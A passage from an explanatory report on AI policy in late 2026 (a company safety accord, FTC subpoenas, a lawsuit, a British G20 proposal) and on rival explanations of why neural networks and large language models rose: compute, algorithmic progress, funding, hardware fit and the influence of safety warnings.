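| December 31, 2026 | Announce a timetable for technical safety controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Aim to hold a meeting of the board committee |

Some of this already existed. OpenAI has had a board committee on safety since 2024. Outside audits would be a larger change, and SB 1047 would have made them compulsory. Financial auditors work to shared accounting standards, and executives can go to prison for deceiving them. Under the accord, each company chooses its own AI auditor, and the deadline for choosing one is a month before the deadline for the standards covering the controls the auditor will check. Stan points out that the accord sets no deadline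 for finishing an audit. The audit reports go to the company's own directors, so the public may never learn that a company failed an audit.

### Subpoenas, a lawsuit and a British proposal

In mid-October the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer protection law, confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI in an inquiry that began that summer. CBS News reported that the FTC wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy. The agency can already act, without a new AI law, against a company that treats customers unfairly or deceives them, for instance by promising safeguards that do not work. Later in October it demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives. Anthropic said the inquiry could bring significant costs and change how it designs its models, according to Axios. The companies have to answer the FTC, but by early December it had not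 accused them of breaking the law.

On November 12 Public Citizen and other non-profits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco to block further development of the most advanced models, a demand close to the pause proposed in 2023. The suit rests on California's law against unfair business practices and, Claims Journal reported, cites company leaders' warnings that AI could threaten humanity. By early December it had not stopped any development. The plaintiffs will have to persuade a judge that this law lets a court halt a whole line of research, and they seem unlikely to succeed. But the case could make executives more cautious about warning the public, because lawyers may quote their statements in court.

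Governments have made less progress together. Within days of signing the accord, Trump rejected calls to work with China on AI safety, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026). In November, after meeting Xi Jinping in Shenzhen, he said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails", but gave no details.

On November 30 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on nations to agree that people must always keep control of AI. He warned that AI might soon begin to improve itself without human direction. Britain will lead the G20 group of large economies in 2027, and Burnham wants its members to sign a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses. The compact is still only a proposal, while all the G20's members, including China and Russia, have endorsed American-backed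 principles that favor light regulation and advise against new regulatory agencies. Burnham has also indicated that international principles should come before a British AI law, which a parliamentary committee requested in September and which Britain could pass without other countries' consent.

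## Rival explanations of why AI took this path

The models that governments were trying to control in 2026 are neural networks, which date from the 1950s and were out of favor for most of the time since. People usually explain their eventual success in one of four ways: computers became cheap, researchers had better ideas, somebody paid for them, or they happened to suit the chips on sale. These explanations overlap, but each is supported by measurements and fails to fit at least one case.

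### Computing power

A month after OpenAI announced GPT-2, Sutton (2019), a pioneer of reinforcement learning, used the history of AI to make the case for computing power in *The Bitter Lesson*. In his account, researchers build their own knowledge of a subject into their programs, which always helps at first and is satisfying to them. In time the programs stop improving, and the built-in knowledge even holds them back. The breakthrough then comes from people who took the opposite approach and used far more computation, through search or learning. Sutton's examples were chess, Go, speech recognition and vision. The machine that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, and researchers who had tried to program an understanding of the game objected that people did not play that way.

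Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022), in *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, estimated the training compute of more than 100 milestone systems.

| Period | Systems | Time for training compute to double |
|---|---|---|
| 1952–2010 | All | 21.3 months |
| 2010–2022 | Ordinary | 5.7 months |
| Late 2015–2022 | Very large, mostly corporate | 9.9 months |

Sutton attributed the growth in computation to its falling price, which fits the years before 2010. At that earlier rate, training compute would have grown about 110-fold over the next twelve years, but it grew about 40 million-fold. Falling prices cannot explain a difference that large. People also had to move their work to graphics chips, buy many more of them and run them for longer.

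Sutton's account explains why AlphaGo Zero and GPT-3 both did well with so little built-in knowledge, but it doesn't explain why GPT-3 could translate and write code while AlphaGo Zero could only play Go. AlphaGo Zero, the version of DeepMind's Go program that learned without any human games, came out in 2017, three years before GPT-3. GPT-3 took only about 1.5 times as much compute to train, according to an estimate that Sevilla and colleagues cite. Its ability to translate and write code depended on somebody's decision to train it on text.

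### Ideas

An improved method can be measured by the compute it saves. A design that reaches the same error with half the computation has the same effect as doubling the number of chips. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) used more than 200 language model evaluations from 2012 to 2023 to fit a scaling law that included the passage of time. It estimated that the compute needed for a given level of predictive accuracy had halved about every 8 months, with an uncertainty range of 5 to 14 months.

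Training GPT-3 took 3.15 × 10²³ FLOP in 2020. Forty months later there had been time for five halvings, which save a factor of 2⁵ = 32. By September 2023, a laboratory could therefore have matched GPT-3's predictions with

3.15 × 10²³ / 32 = 9.8 × 10²¹ FLOP.

A model trained with GPT-3's full compute and the newer methods would have performed as well as one trained with about 10²⁵ FLOP and the methods of 2020.

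By the same arithmetic, better methods cut the compute needed by a factor of about 22,000 from 2014 to 2023, while the compute used in training grew about a million-fold. On a logarithmic scale, better methods therefore supplied about 42 percent of the combined growth and compute the rest. In a second analysis, Ho and colleagues attribute 60 to 95 percent of the improvement in prediction to scaling.

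Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to explain the factor of 22,000. They removed recent innovations from a small transformer and measured how much compute each one saved. Together, the improvements they tested, including the transformer itself, reduced compute by a factor of only 7.9 at that size. Adding published estimates for improvements they could not test brought the total to less than 100.

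Much of the missing gain appeared when they compared transformers of several sizes with the LSTM, the recurrent network that most language researchers had used before. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute to reach a modest level of accuracy and 29 times as much to reach a better one. Gundlach and colleagues extended these trends to the training budgets of 2023:

| Change | Compute saved at 2023 budgets |
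|---|---|
| From the LSTM to the early transformer | 352 times |
| From OpenAI's 2020 advice on model size to DeepMind's of 2022 | 3.7 times |
| All other improvements they included | 2.6 times |
| Total | About 3,360 times |

If the transformer's advantage grows with size, a company that buys more chips every year will appear to make algorithmic progress even if nobody there has a new idea. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) suggests that growing compute may also have led researchers to develop methods that work best at large scale.

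Anson Ho, who led the 2024 study, reviews this evidence in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*. He objects that the LSTM experiments used less than 10¹⁷ FLOP, so applying their results to large models requires a very large extrapolation. He also says that correcting one assumption in his own study might make its growth rate nine times slower. Estimates of the yearly gain range from 1.1 to 300 times, he says. His best guess is about 10 times a year, but he doubts that better algorithms alone could produce that. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so a gain of 10 times a year would make DeepSeek-V3 about a million times more efficient, although the two designs are not very different.

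Better training text probably explains part of the gap. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, trained small models with each year's published methods on each year's public text. Between 2019 and 2025, improvements in the text produced a 12.0-fold saving and improvements in the models a 3.7-fold saving. They warn that careful text selection may matter less for large models, and they think changes to the models were valuable mainly for making it possible to use more compute.

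Ideas alone do not explain the history of convolutional networks well. AlexNet's design was much like one that Yann LeCun had described in 1998, so its main idea was already 14 years old. In 2022 the researcher Andrej Karpathy rebuilt LeCun's 1989 digit reader at its original size and trained it with modern methods. Ho and colleagues report that its error rate fell by 60 percent, which is a large improvement, but it was still a small digit reader.

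Governments considering limits on compute need to know how far ideas can replace it. Gundlach and colleagues expect such limits to slow algorithmic progress too, because the best algorithms show their value only at large scale. Anthropic is less sure and, according to Lorica, warns that companies facing a limit on pretraining could use the time to find better ways to train. Both could happen, because a laboratory short of chips has more reason to look for more efficient methods but fewer chances to test them at full scale.

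### Patronage

According to the third explanation, the people who pay for AI decide which methods anyone can try on a large scale and who may use the results. DARPA was the main funder of AI in the United States from the 1960s through the 1990s. IBM had helped start the field and could have been another major funder. But the National Research Council recounts that around 1960 an internal IBM report argued strongly against broad support for AI, and the company's interest cooled.

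Companies have since replaced the government as the main source of money. In 1988, American federal agencies spent a total of $274 million on AI research. *Ten Hard Problems in Artificial Intelligence We Must Get Right* (Leech, Garfinkel and colleagues, 2024) puts private investment at $96 billion worldwide in 2023, compared with $11.7 billion of public spending in the United States. Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson reported in *Science* in 2023 that industry's share of the largest AI models had risen from 11 percent in 2010 to 96 percent in 2021.

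The change in who funded AI research explains some things that computing power does not, such as why the best models are commercial products and why their makers keep the details secret. Leech and colleagues could diagram everything that went into GPT-2, but not any later leading system, because companies had stopped disclosing even the number of parameters.

Patronage is much worse at explaining which method won. DARPA planned to spend $1 billion on Strategic Computing but did not get the machines it wanted. When the agency stopped paying for speech recognition in 1976, IBM continued its own work and made important contributions. The Toronto group won the ImageNet contest with two gaming graphics cards, and most of the corporate money came afterwards. With GPT-3 the money came first. Microsoft had invested $1 billion before anyone knew what such a large model could do, although OpenAI was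 enlarging a design that had already worked at smaller sizes.

### Luck with the hardware

*The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020) argues that a research idea can win because it suits the available hardware and software, even if it is no better than its rivals. On this view, neural networks lost out for decades because they lacked suitable hardware, until the video game industry paid for chips that happened to work well for them. If Hooker is right, other approaches may have failed only because nobody built a chip that suited them.

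The effect could get stronger as chips become more specialized. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) gives the example of text diffusion, in which a model drafts a whole passage and refines it repeatedly instead of writing one token at a time. If manufacturers design their chips around the transformer, text diffusion might look worse than it is.

The LISP machines of the 1980s are the best counterexample to the hardware lottery. Companies designed them specially for symbolic AI, and few approaches have ever had such suitable hardware, but expert systems still proved brittle. Researchers can also influence what manufacturers build, as *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) points out. Leech and colleagues call the hardware explanation incomplete because many researchers wrongly believed that a large neural network would get stuck in a poor solution or simply memorize its training data, and better chips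 would not have changed their minds.

Gundlach's LSTM experiments partly test whether the transformer succeeded only because it suited the chips. They compare the designs by number of operations instead of hours of training, which excludes the transformer's advantage in keeping a graphics chip busier. The transformer still performs better, and by more at larger sizes, so its fit with the chips was not the only reason it succeeded. But Gundlach and colleagues found very little research on how to scale up LSTMs, while many people had spent years learning to scale transformers, so some of the LSTM's disadvantage may come from neglect. A fair comparison would give an abandoned design the same money and years of adjustment, which few companies have a reason to pay for.

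### Did the warnings hasten AI?

In February 2023 Sam Altman wrote on Twitter that Eliezer Yudkowsky had "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else". Yudkowsky had spent about twenty years warning that AGI would probably kill everyone, but Altman credited him with interesting many people in AGI, helping DeepMind get funded and being critical in the decision to start OpenAI. Altman was teasing a critic, but many people who share Yudkowsky's fears take the charge seriously. Some of its premises are better supported than others.

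For the warnings to explain AI's path, they must have brought in people and money that AI would not otherwise have had. This is largely true of the first money. Peter Thiel met DeepMind's founders through Yudkowsky's conference, OpenAI's founders wanted someone other than Google to build AGI first, and Anthropic's founders wanted a safer laboratory than OpenAI. Ambitious people who are warned that a machine could take over the world also hear that such a machine is possible and that it matters who builds it. But Shane Legg and Demis Hassabis already wanted to build AGI when they met Thiel. Elon Musk gave OpenAI $38 million, only about 0.3 percent of the $13 billion that Microsoft later invested. Microsoft invested because it was worried about competition from Google, not about the dangers of AI.

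For the charge to hold, the new laboratories must also have done something important earlier than others would have. The compute data give some support for this, because the trend of very large models that Sevilla and colleagues identify begins with DeepMind's AlphaGo. However, they chose by intuition which systems belonged to that trend. When they looked only at record-setting models, they found that compute grew equally fast before and after September 2015. OpenAI's decision to build GPT-3 is stronger evidence, since Google had invented the transformer and had more computers. But Google was moving in the same direction. In January 2020, four months before GPT-3, it announced the chatbot Meena, which had 2.6 billion parameters compared with GPT-3's 175 billion.

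Finally, the warnings must have sped AI up more than they slowed it down. Anthropic held back Claude for more than half a year, and OpenAI took nine months to release the full GPT-2. These delays were short, and neither stopped other companies. The release of ChatGPT, however, made Google and Microsoft hurry. Even so, Paul Christiano and Oliver Habryka, who disagreed about how much harm the release had done, both estimated that it sped up the arrival of very advanced AI by weeks.

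One reply is that AI would have taken this path even without the people who worried about AGI. Training compute began to grow faster around 2010, before DeepMind had published anything. Progress was also about as fast in image recognition, where those people played little part, as in language. The compute needed for a given result in image recognition halved about every nine months, by an estimate that Ho and colleagues cite, compared with about every eight months in language.

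The companies' own records could provide better evidence. If Google or Baidu had approved a model of GPT-3's size before OpenAI published its results, OpenAI changed the timing very little. If they approved one only afterwards, and cited OpenAI as the reason, OpenAI changed the timing more. Showing that rivals caught up quickly is not enough, because copying a known success is much easier than deciding to risk millions of dollars on an unproven approach. Investors' letters and minutes from 2010 to 2019 would also show whether anyone else was prepared to fund a laboratory that talked openly about AGI.

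From the evidence now public, it seems most likely that the warnings brought the first very large language models forward by perhaps a year or two, but had little effect on the growth in computing that made these models possible.

### What independent discovery leaves open

People who consider AI's path inevitable often point to ideas that several people had independently. The sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 such discoveries and inventions in 1922, and back-propagation is a later example. If four or five people found the same method within thirty years, the loss of any one of them would probably have made little difference.

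There are two reasons to be careful with this argument. Historians search for earlier inventors of methods that became famous, so they can easily overlook ideas that only one person had, or that nobody had. Researchers who seem independent may also have shared teachers, journals or employers. For example, Joel Hestness and his colleagues at Baidu's Silicon Valley laboratory reported in 2017 that errors fall along a predictable curve as training data grow, more than two years before OpenAI published its scaling law. Dario Amodei, who helped write OpenAI's paper, had worked at that laboratory until 2015.

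The Baidu case also shows that a discovery does little to determine when the technology based on it arrives. Baidu had such a curve first, but its own giant language model came more than a year after GPT-3. Back-propagation was widely known for 26 years before the ImageNet contest of 2012. Even a five-year delay in building large language models could have mattered a great deal, because researchers would have had more time to study how to control them, although they would have had only small models to study.

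Repeated discoveries also don't determine who owns the result. Google published the transformer for anyone to use, and the same basic design is now in models that DeepSeek gives away and models that OpenAI keeps secret. In the 1960s a government agency paid for most American AI research, and it could have remained the main funder if Congress had been willing to spend billions of dollars on computers.

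Safety practice is even harder to predict from the technology. OpenAI and DeepSeek released their first reasoning models four months apart but made opposite choices about whether to train the models' written reasoning to be harmless.
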